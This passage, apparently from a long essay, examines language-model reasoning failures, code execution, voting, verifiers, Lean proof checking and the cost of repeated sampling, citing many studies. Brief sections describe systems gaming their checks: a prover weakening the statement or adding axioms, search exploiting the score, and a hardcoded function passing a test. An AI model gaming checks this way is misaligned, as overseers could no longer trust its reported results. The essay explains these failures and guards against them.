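| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names and numbers had little effect on the strongest models' scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that even the larger drops would not be statistically significant under a test that Desi Ivanova and colleagues consider more suitable.

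Irrelevant remarks cause drops that are much too large to dismiss in this way. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The arithmetic was easy, so this was an error of understanding. Some of the remarks might confuse people too. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether the donated ones count.

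### Apple's four puzzles

The Apple experiment that Marcus cited in 2025 tested longer procedures. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi**, with more discs.
- **Checker Jumping**, in which red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping.
- **River Crossing**, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present.
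- **Blocks World**, the block-stacking problem that Kambhampati's group gave GPT-4.

A simulator checked every move. The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens of output. They compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same family, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds' accuracy fell to nearly zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. They also wrote shorter chains of thought as they approached the collapse, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

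The length of the solution did not fully explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in thinking mode, almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, so they may have been rare in the models' training data. This fits Marcus's view that networks do best close to their training examples.

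In one test, Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it, and the same thing happened with Checker Jumping. A model that can't follow an algorithm it has been given has a problem with execution, whether or not it could have found the algorithm itself.

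### The dispute over the Apple results

Lawsen's comment, written mostly by Claude Opus, made three main objections to the Apple paper. Long answers risked running into output limits. River Crossing with six or more pairs has no solution if the boat holds three people, yet models scored zero for not finding one. Asking for a list of moves tests whether a model will type out a solution more than whether it understands the puzzle. Lawsen asked several models for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

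The comment's objection to River Crossing was sound, although Marcus dismisses the comment as an error-ridden joke in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. Apple's revised paper leaves out River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. Shojaee and colleagues point out that models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, so the paper's main finding on that puzzle still holds.

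Output limits can't explain the collapse at eight discs, because by Lawsen's own estimate, 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 discs. Lawsen replies that models sometimes stop early by choice, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255.

They also tested whether random token sampling was to blame by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token. R1 did slightly worse this way. It solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles with normal sampling, but its accuracy collapsed at that size without sampling.

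Neither result rules out a steady rate of small errors. Removing the randomness won't help when the network rates the wrong token as most probable, which can happen. The formula also predicts early mistakes. With 99.9% accuracy per token and ten tokens per move, the first error would come after about 100 moves on average, however long the full solution was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve, which is a better sign of some further problem. Even so, the point of the first error would vary a good deal by chance.

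### What newer models still get wrong

The models in the two Apple papers are now old. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly handled the scrambled competition problems of Golikov and colleagues, even though scrambling is a much harsher change than swapping names and numbers. Brittlebench still found that rewording lowered performance, but it gave GPT-5 little chance to reason.

Newer models do worse when they have to track how a situation changes, as in the game worlds of Liu and colleagues. The Tower of Hanoi also requires this, since the solver has to keep track of where every disc is after each move.

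GPT-5 also made mistakes on small versions of that puzzle. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave it the rules and pictures of the starting and finishing positions, and asked for a plan. On versions with at most four blocks, 84% of its 50 plans were optimal and 16% were invalid. These versions can be solved in 15 moves or fewer, so output limits didn't cause the mistakes, though GPT-5 may have misread some of the pictures.

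These results suggest that the strongest models have become much less sensitive to wording, at least when they can reason at length, but still make errors when tracking the effects of actions. The results don't show how far Apple's point of collapse has moved. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the Apple puzzles on the leading models of 2026, with the corrected sizes and the same grading.

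### How code execution works

Early forms of code execution, such as Program-Aided Language Models (2022) and the similar Program-of-Thought, ran the model's program and took the output as the answer. Today's agents use a loop:

1. The harness tells the model that it can run code, and how to ask for this.
2. The model writes a program, one token at a time, like any other text.
3. The harness runs the program, usually in an environment isolated from the rest of the computer.
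4. The harness adds the output, or any error message, to the model's input.
5. The model answers the question, or changes the program and runs it again.

A Python program for the Tower of Hanoi takes a few lines:

```python
def hanoi(n, source, spare, target):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, source, target, spare)
        print(source, "to", target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, source, target)

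hanoi(10, "A", "B", "C")
```

The function calls itself to move the smaller discs out of the way, prints the move for the largest one, and calls itself again to put the smaller discs back on top. With ten discs it prints 1,023 moves. Changing 10 to 15 makes it print 32,767, but the model writes no more code than before. The computer keeps track of the unfinished steps in its memory, so the model doesn't have to copy them from one token to the next.

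The loop also lets the model fix some of its own errors. If it misspells a variable name, Python returns an error message and the model can try again, but a wrong formula usually produces no error message.

### The Apple puzzles with an interpreter

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave four models the Apple puzzles with and without Python, using Program-of-Thought. The table gives the number of successes in five attempts, first without Python and then with it:

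| Puzzle | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 9 discs | 0 → 5 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 5 |
| Checker Jumping, 3 of each colour | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs | 0 → 0 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Blocks World, 3 blocks | 4 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 2 | 5 → 5 |
| Blocks World, 9 blocks | 0 → 1 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 5 |

The improvement on the Tower of Hanoi is the largest possible. With code execution, all four models also succeeded every time with 13 discs, but that comparison is less fair because none of them had enough output tokens to list all 8,191 moves themselves. Listing the moves for nine discs takes about 5,100 tokens, which was within every model's limit.

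Song and colleagues also had the models write a program and then work through it themselves, without an interpreter. With nine discs, all four models failed every time. They needed a computer to run the program. Together with Apple's finding that supplying the algorithm didn't help, this is strong evidence that these models' trouble with the Tower of Hanoi lay mainly in carrying out the steps.

With Python, the two reasoning models solved Blocks World every time, at every size tested. The two ordinary models did worse on three blocks with Python than without it, because they now had to write a working program and usually failed. Python therefore increased the stronger models' advantage, which supports the view that a tool only helps a network that can use it well.

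Checker Jumping with three checkers of each colour takes only 15 moves, and a short search program could find them. The models' programs must have been wrong or have printed the moves in a form that the grader rejected. The River Crossing result is doubtful because Song and colleagues also report four successes out of five for DeepSeek-R1 with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs, using Apple's boat sizes. According to Lawsen, those puzzles have no solution, so the grading or the set-up may contain an error.

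Other critics of the Apple paper also blamed the lack of tools. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, accept the data but argue that the conclusion depends on features of the experiment. The Decoder reports that models with tools solved harder puzzles in Khan and colleagues' own tests. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study reasoning, and compare using a tool to solving an integral with software in a maths exam. They also doubt that a model that can't follow steps reliably could write complex code. The Tower of Hanoi results show that such a model can still write code that works, at least when the code is simple.

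However, the code for this puzzle is also well known. *Programming Puzzles* (2021) reports that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, solved a version of it and added a link to the Wikipedia article. When the researchers replaced the word "disks" in the variable names with something uninformative, Codex seemed unable to solve it. Newer models are far better programmers, but the example shows why success on a famous puzzle is weak evidence that a model can work out a method for itself.

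### A correct run of the wrong program

As the ferry example showed, an interpreter runs a mistaken program as faithfully as a correct one. The mistake can also come from misreading the question. Here is how o1-mini's mistake about the kiwis would look in Python:

```python
friday = 44
saturday = 58
sunday = 2 * friday - 5
print(friday + saturday + sunday)
```

The program runs without an error and prints 185. Every operation is correct, but nothing in the question justifies subtracting five. Rerunning the program, even on a better computer, would give the same result. The only way to fix the mistake is to reread the question and notice that the small kiwis still count toward the total.

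Tools can also weaken a model's reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points, but that models often relied too heavily on the output and reasoned less thoroughly. The more often they called a tool, the less coherent their reasoning became. This matters more when someone wants a proof than when they only want the answer to a sum, because a correct final line doesn't make a proof valid.

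*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) tested six models that could call tools to examine images, and found that they often ignored what the tools returned. A minority of the runs produced most of the improvement in accuracy, so a system's score with tools can hide large differences in how much the tools helped from one run to the next. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) gave models a table for tracking the remaining possibilities in a deduction game. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, made wrong deductions about as often with the table as without it.

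### A robot with a symbolic planner

In these experiments, a language model writes the program. Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University tested a different design, in which a symbolic planner chooses the moves and neural networks carry them out. Their task was a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which a simulated robot arm moves blocks instead of discs.

They compared the hybrid with π0, a vision-language-action model. Such a model takes in camera images and a written command, and puts out arm movements. One version of π0 learned the whole task end to end, under the single command "Play Towers of Hanoi". Another version received a correct plan, one instruction at a time. The hybrid used neural networks to locate the blocks and control the arm, and a standard planning program to work out the order of moves. These are the success rates, in percent:

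| Task | Hybrid | π0, end to end | π0, given a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99.0 | 87.0 | 59.6 |
| Three blocks | 95.0 | 34.0 | 0 |
| Four blocks | 78.0 | 0 | 0 |

The hybrid also trained for only 34 minutes, on 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, none of them full games. Each version of π0 trained for more than a day and a half on 300 episodes, half of them full games with three blocks. Training π0 used about 80 times as much energy as training the hybrid.

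The results are less clear about planning. A three-block game takes seven moves. If each move succeeded independently at the rates in the top row, the hybrid would finish 0.99⁷ = 93% of games and the end-to-end model 0.87⁷ = 38%. Those figures are close to the real ones, so most of the gap on three blocks could come from the hybrid's greater skill at picking up and placing blocks. The failures weren't independent, since many games failed early and most that got past the early moves finished. But Duggan and colleagues also attributed the failures mainly to inaccurate movements, and the version of π0 with a correct plan did worst.

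The four-block game is better evidence for the sceptics. Neither version of π0 had trained on it, and both seemed to repeat the movements for three blocks, which start by putting the top block on the wrong platform for a four-block game. This looks like the failure to extrapolate that Marcus has described since the 1990s. But the version with the right instructions made the same mistake, so the network failed to follow a new plan, and a planner alone would not have fixed that.

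Marcus thinks the study vindicates the Apple paper, though he concedes that the hybrid is purpose-built and that he would prefer a general system. The hybrid is only partly purpose-built, since its planning program works for any task that someone can describe in the program's formal language, and the hybrid inferred the rules from the demonstrations. But people had to label the states in those demonstrations, and the system learned separate skills for picking up and placing blocks. The end-to-end model also had to infer the rules from examples, but without those labels. The comparison therefore shows that explicit structure helps a great deal on a task that fits it well, but it can't show that robots in general, or language models, need a symbolic planner.

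Two other robot studies help show how general the result is. *NS-VLA* (2026) added a symbolic plan to a vision-language-action model and tested it on ten tasks with a real arm. It succeeded 60% of the time, against 40% for a model without the plan, over 100 trials each. The gain was smaller than in the Tufts study, but the tasks were more varied. In *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025), general-purpose models completed the Tower of Hanoi with a robot in multiple trials, using a scene graph, a structured record of the objects and their arrangement. This suggests a robot can manage without a purpose-built planner, although the sceptics could fairly count the scene graph as a symbolic aid.

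The Tufts study did not test a system in which GPT-5 writes and runs a program to plan the moves and the hybrid's arm controllers carry them out. This comparison would have been especially useful because, if the system had matched the hybrid, a general model with an ordinary interpreter would have been enough. It would not have settled whether a model that calls Python counts as a hybrid.

### Separating method from execution

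The best way to find out which reasoning failures code execution fixes would be to test current models on newly invented puzzles, so that they couldn't recall a published solution. Each solution would have to be short enough for the models to write out. Researchers would ask each model to solve the puzzle without running code, to do the same with the algorithm supplied, and to write a program for a computer to run. They would also grade the programs on several sizes of puzzle, and add irrelevant details to half of the questions.

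If a model failed with the algorithm supplied but wrote a correct program, its weakness would be in executing the steps, and an interpreter would fix it almost completely. Running code would not fix the weakness if the model's programs were also wrong, or if irrelevant details misled it just as often with Python as without, because the model would then be failing to understand the problem.

Repeating the unaided tests on each new generation of models would show whether the weakness is permanent. If per-step accuracy kept rising, so that models could follow a supplied algorithm for ten times as many steps every year or two, Marcus's claim that networks can't reliably apply a rule would look increasingly weak. If models kept collapsing at about the same point while getting better at writing programs, he would have good evidence that exact execution needs a separate symbolic component.

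## Turning unreliable guesses into checked answers: verifiers and search

An interpreter runs the model's program whether or not it is correct. A verifier can reject a wrong program or answer and make the model try again, so a system can be right most of the time even if the model inside it is usually wrong. How well this works depends on how often the model is right, how many attempts it makes, and how many wrong answers the verifier accepts.

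### More attempts and an imperfect check

Suppose each attempt at a problem has the same chance p of being right, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that is right 5% of the time has a 40% chance of producing at least one right answer in ten attempts, and a 99.4% chance in 100. Researchers use "coverage" to mean the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right.

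Something still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer, but also a share f of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts by the same model, 500 are right and 9,500 are wrong. If f is 5%, the verifier accepts the 500 right answers and 475 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 51% of the time. In general,

chance that an accepted answer is right = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

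If f is 0.1%, the result is 98%. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so more attempts can't take the system above that limit. They only make the verifier more likely to accept something.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, combines the two effects for a system that submits one of its accepted answers at random. If s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt, then

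chance of submitting a right answer = (p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ).

With p at 5%, this gives:

| Attempts | Perfect verifier (%) | f = 0.1% (%) | f = 5% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 40.1 | 40.0 | 32.9 |
| 100 | 99.4 | 97.6 | 51.3 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 51.3 |

Harder problems need stricter verifiers. If only one attempt in 1,000 is right, a verifier that accepts 0.1% of wrong answers will accept about as many wrong answers as right ones. To bring the share of accepted answers that are right back to 98%, it could accept only about one wrong answer in 50,000. People mostly use search when right answers are rare, and small flaws in the verifier do the most damage in those cases.

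Real problems also differ in difficulty, which makes coverage lower than the simple formula predicts. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### Do errors have to compound?

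A system also has to get every step of a long task right. LeCun (2024) used this to argue, in slides for a talk at Harvard, that language models are "doomed". He reasoned that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This is the same formula that gave the baseline for the Tower of Hanoi. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

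A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 1,000 steps without an error only 0.004% of the time. But engineers have long built reliable computers and communication links from parts that make mistakes, by adding error correction. A simple version is to run each step three times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three runs are wrong, which has probability

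3e²(1 − e) + e³,

or about 0.03% if e is 1%. Over 1,000 steps, the results are:

| Votes per step | Error rate per step (%) | Chance of completing 1,000 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 74 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 99 |

In this calculation, using five times the computation turns near-certain failure into near-certain success, assuming that the runs make their errors independently. If the model makes the same mistake every time, taking three votes instead of one doesn't improve accuracy.

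LeCun's formula also assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but says researchers have to test whether these assumptions hold in systems guided by a verifier. A reasoning model violates the second assumption when it detects an error and goes back to correct it. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

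Without the independence assumption, a language model's errors could compound either more slowly or faster than the formula predicts. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy falls more slowly than that, and that different attempts tend to contain different mistakes, which is why majority votes work. But *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on long, repetitive tasks, errors accumulated faster than independence would predict, typically after 10 to 300 items.

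One possible reason is that a model reads its own earlier mistakes as part of its input. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a rough model in which the error rate at step t is

q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹,

where q is the error rate at the first step and c measures how much earlier errors raise later ones. If c were 1%, the error rate would be 2.7 times as high at step 100 as at step 1. Nobody has fitted this formula to data, but it suggests a remedy, which is to give each step a fresh input without the history.

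### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined fresh inputs with voting. They chose the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does no long reasoning. Their system, MAKER, works as follows:

1. A program gives the model the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model sees nothing else.
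2. The model returns the next move and the position that results.
3. The program discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The program keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning position becomes the input for the next step.

If there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins a step with probability

pᵈ / (pᵈ + (1 − p)ᵈ),

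where p is the chance that a single vote is right and d is the required lead. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000. At exactly that rate, a system without voting would have practically no chance of finishing. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks don't need many more votes per step.

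MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The model had no interpreter, so the network produced every move. This is strong evidence against the claim that errors must ruin any long answer, although LeCun could fairly argue that using a separate model call for each move is a major redesign.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether models can work out a method, because the prompt supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues did this deliberately, to separate execution from what they call insight. They also acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle. Their system relies on ordinary software to count the votes and pass the position along, so its success partly supports the sceptics. In preliminary experiments, models also broke down the task themselves, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

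### How independent were the errors?

Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. With an error rate of about one in 1,000, each run would contain roughly ten errors, so the model wasn't failing on the same steps each time. But the sample was too small to rule out a few especially error-prone steps in a million.

The full run contained some shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. With overlong and badly formatted responses included, the number was much higher. Discarding those responses removed some of the shared errors, which helped more than the small improvement in average accuracy. One step still took 18 rounds of voting.

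Voting can't fix a step where the model's most likely answer is wrong. If the right move has a 40% chance on each vote, it wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three votes and less than 2% of the time when it is ten. A single step like that would probably have ruined the run. Most practical tasks vary far more from step to step than the Tower of Hanoi, so they may contain more such steps. Rewording the prompt between votes or using different models might make shared errors rarer, but only a check that doesn't depend on the models' agreement can catch an error they all make.

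### Proposal, critique and revision

The LLM-Modulo design uses checks of this kind. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, place the model in a loop with external critics:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. The model translates the plan into whatever format each critic needs.
3. Hard critics check that the plan is correct, for example that it never picks up a block with another on top, or that a trip stays within budget. Soft critics, which can be language models, comment on matters such as style.
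4. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt. This might say only that the plan failed, or it might list every fault and suggest a repair.
5. The model revises the plan, and the loop repeats until every hard critic accepts it or the system reaches a limit.

A plan that passes the hard critics is correct if the critics are sound and their description of the task is accurate. But the design doesn't guarantee that the model will ever propose one.

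GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of 600 Blocks World problems. With a standard plan-checking program as the critic, accuracy rose to 82% within 15 rounds, and it reached 70% on Logistics, a problem about delivering packages. On a version of Blocks World with disguised names, accuracy with the critic reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed anything close to a working plan. In a travel-planning test, GPT-3.5 Turbo did about six times as well with critics as without them, but the best earlier result was 0.7%, so most of its plans still failed.

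These experiments are from 2023 and 2024, and current models would probably propose better plans. The experiments also don't show how much the critiques helped. If a model had a 34% chance of solving each Blocks World problem, 15 independent attempts with a perfect verifier would solve 99.8% of them, even without critiques. The 82% result suggests that some problems were much harder than others, or that the model kept repeating its mistakes. To measure the value of the critiques, researchers would have to compare them with a bare "try again" over the same number of rounds.

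Kambhampati and colleagues concede that an ordinary planning program can use orders of magnitude less computation on problems it can handle. They see the loop as more useful for problems that nobody can describe fully in a planner's formal language. But such problems may lack a complete set of hard critics, in which case passing every check doesn't guarantee a good plan.

### Proofs that a program can check

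Mathematics offers the nearest thing to a sound verifier for difficult work. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes both a statement and its proof as code. Here is a very short example:

```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` states that adding two natural numbers in either order gives the same result. The part after it is the proof, which here just cites a theorem already in Lean's library. A small program called the kernel uses fixed logical rules to check that the proof establishes the statement. If the model invents a theorem or skips a necessary step, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing it sounds. This makes f in the earlier formula close to zero, so even a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts can be useful.

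A system trying to find a proof could still cheat by changing the statement to an easier one or by adding the conclusion as an axiom. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, guards against this in a benchmark built from unsolved problems. A program called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the original statement and uses only permitted axioms. Lean itself could contain bugs, but Epoch AI expects false acceptances to be extremely rare.

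The kernel can't check whether the Lean statement means what the mathematician intended. If someone writes "for every number" instead of "for every number greater than two", the model may correctly prove or disprove the wrong claim. A person has to read the statement, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. For the Erdős benchmark, the mathematician Thomas Bloom reviewed every statement that Epoch AI had translated automatically.

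Translating the proof can be far harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's solution to a problem about distances between points took 18 pages in mathematical English but 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was so long mainly because the 18-page paper could cite a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A model may therefore find a correct proof and still fail a test that requires Lean.

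### Formal and informal proofs in 2026

A person has to check any proof that doesn't have a Lean version. In a 2026 note called *Claude's Cycles*, the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved "an open problem I'd been working on for several weeks". He called the result a dramatic advance and said he might have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). Knuth knew the problem well enough to be a good judge of the solution. But this is one success, reported without a count of similar attempts that failed, so we can't infer from it how often Claude is right.

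Expert reading becomes a bottleneck when results arrive by the hundred. In October 2026, OpenAI released over 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. Readers need relatively little trust in OpenAI or the model to accept the formalised results, because anyone can check the proofs with Lean's kernel. Experts can then concentrate on whether the formal statements are faithful and interesting. For the other results, somebody has to read the whole argument, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned of possible errors in them.

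A high success rate would only partly help. If 95 out of 100 unformalised papers were correct, a reader of one would still not know whether it was among the five bad ones. Language models might find some of the errors, but passing a model's review is much weaker evidence than passing the kernel's check. The formalised results may also be easier than the rest, so formalising them successfully doesn't show that the others are right.

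### Searching for better programs

Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, but solutions to many engineering problems can be scored, for example by how fast a program runs. A search can use the score to build on partial successes. In FunSearch, which Kambhampati and colleagues cite as related to LLM-Modulo, a language model suggests programs and a symbolic evaluator tests them. AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, applies the same idea to larger programs.

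Suppose the ferry port wants a program that assigns ships to berths. An evaluator runs an initial program on recorded arrivals and measures the average wait. The model then receives some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and suggests changes. The evaluator scores the new versions, the search keeps a varied selection of good ones, and the cycle repeats, perhaps thousands of times. The search can make progress even if most changes are useless, because later attempts build on the few that help.

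The search can exploit any difference between the score and the actual goal. If the evaluator uses only last summer's arrivals, the winning program may contain rules that happen to suit that summer. If it counts only the average wait, the program may leave one ship outside the harbour all night. Testing the program on new arrival data would reveal the first fault, but only someone who cared about the longest wait would think to look for the second.

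### Repeated sampling and its limits in 2024

Two papers from 2024 make the case for repeated sampling and describe its main limitation. The models tested are now old, so the results are useful mainly as history.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the software faults with one attempt. With 250 attempts, at least one passed the software's tests for 56% of the faults, while the best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for a total of $10.80, whereas one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39.

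Without an automatic check, most of the benefit of extra attempts disappeared. On MATH, increasing the attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. But majority voting and a network trained to score answers often failed to select the correct attempt. With either method, the same increase raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, to about 41% at best.

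Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when the automatic check is weak. They used the ordinary tests from two sets of programming exercises to select answers, and a much more thorough set of tests to grade them. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, and some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Brown and colleagues counted passing their software tests as success, so their 56% figure was too high if those tests also missed faults.

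Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, to account for the harm it does. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even without counting the compute they used. A model solves easy problems early, so the problems that still need a twentieth attempt tend to be hard, and a passing program is more likely to be wrong on hard problems. If the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts for a weak model was zero.

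### What search costs

A sound verifier prevents false acceptances, but failed attempts can still be expensive. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, selected for difficulty and interest and all unsolved in August 2026. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computation and up to 72 hours to produce a proof or disproof in Lean.

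A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, at $218 and $247. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three others:

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
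| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Each successful attempt cost at most $1,384, so nearly all the money went on failures. When a company announces that its model solved a famous problem for a few hundred dollars, the price means little unless we also know how many other attempts it made.

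The results also show why the simple coverage formula can mislead. Fourteen of about 190 attempts succeeded, or roughly 7%. If every problem had a 7% chance on each attempt, Astra should have solved about 13 problems. But it solved two every time and failed on 63 every time. For the hardest problems, a better model or a new idea may help more than another hundred attempts.

This was one agent design and one model, and the requirement for a Lean proof made the task harder. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them. Epoch AI notes that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their best mathematical results, so outsiders can't compare the cost of those solutions with Epoch's own.

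Better planning can save some of the money. Iyengar measures the model's and verifier's error rates on a small set of problems with known answers, then uses those rates to decide how many attempts to make and how strictly to check them. On new problems, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried did much worse in at least one setting. Stopping at the first accepted answer also saved 5–25% of the budget on one set of programming problems, with almost no loss of accuracy.

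### Weak tests

Outside formal mathematics, most verifiers check only part of what the user wants. Suppose a developer tests a function for calculating percentage growth with the ferry figures, 1.25 and 1.40 million, and expects the answer 12. This program passes:

```python
def growth(old, new):
    return 12
```

The program is wrong for almost every other pair of numbers. A second test would expose the error, but a program with a subtler bug might pass both tests and fail only when traffic falls.

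Stronger models tend to make subtler mistakes. On a standard set of programming exercises, Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an older, weaker model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. An f measured on last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's. Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often is compatible with this, because weaker models write more wrong programs to begin with. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. At Iyengar's acceptance rates, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, against only 3% of the strong model's.

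Verifiers can also reject good answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a larger set of software faults, an agent fixed 32.5% with a single attempt. The rate fell to 25.1% when a language model had to approve each fix, because the model rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. A strict check is more useful when there are other candidates to try.

### Models that judge models

A language model can judge an essay or a business plan, which no unit test can do. But it may share the weaknesses of the model it is checking. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of maths problems. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers.

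On average, a single call to one of these judges accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. If a model were right 5% of the time, only about 9% of the answers that such a judge accepted would be right. Taking the majority vote of nine calls barely helped, because it raised the acceptance of right answers to 95.5% but also that of wrong answers to 53.4%. As with voting on a step of the Tower of Hanoi, the majority vote strengthened whatever most of the calls already favoured.

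On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less. With nine calls instead of one, the judges accepted wrong answers a quarter less often, and the system's accuracy rose by up to 4.8 percentage points. Extra judges can therefore help, but not reliably, so developers have to measure how often the judges make the same mistake. The answers in this study came from an old Llama model. Newer judges may accept fewer wrong answers, but newer models may also write more convincing ones.

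### Satisfying the checker but not the task

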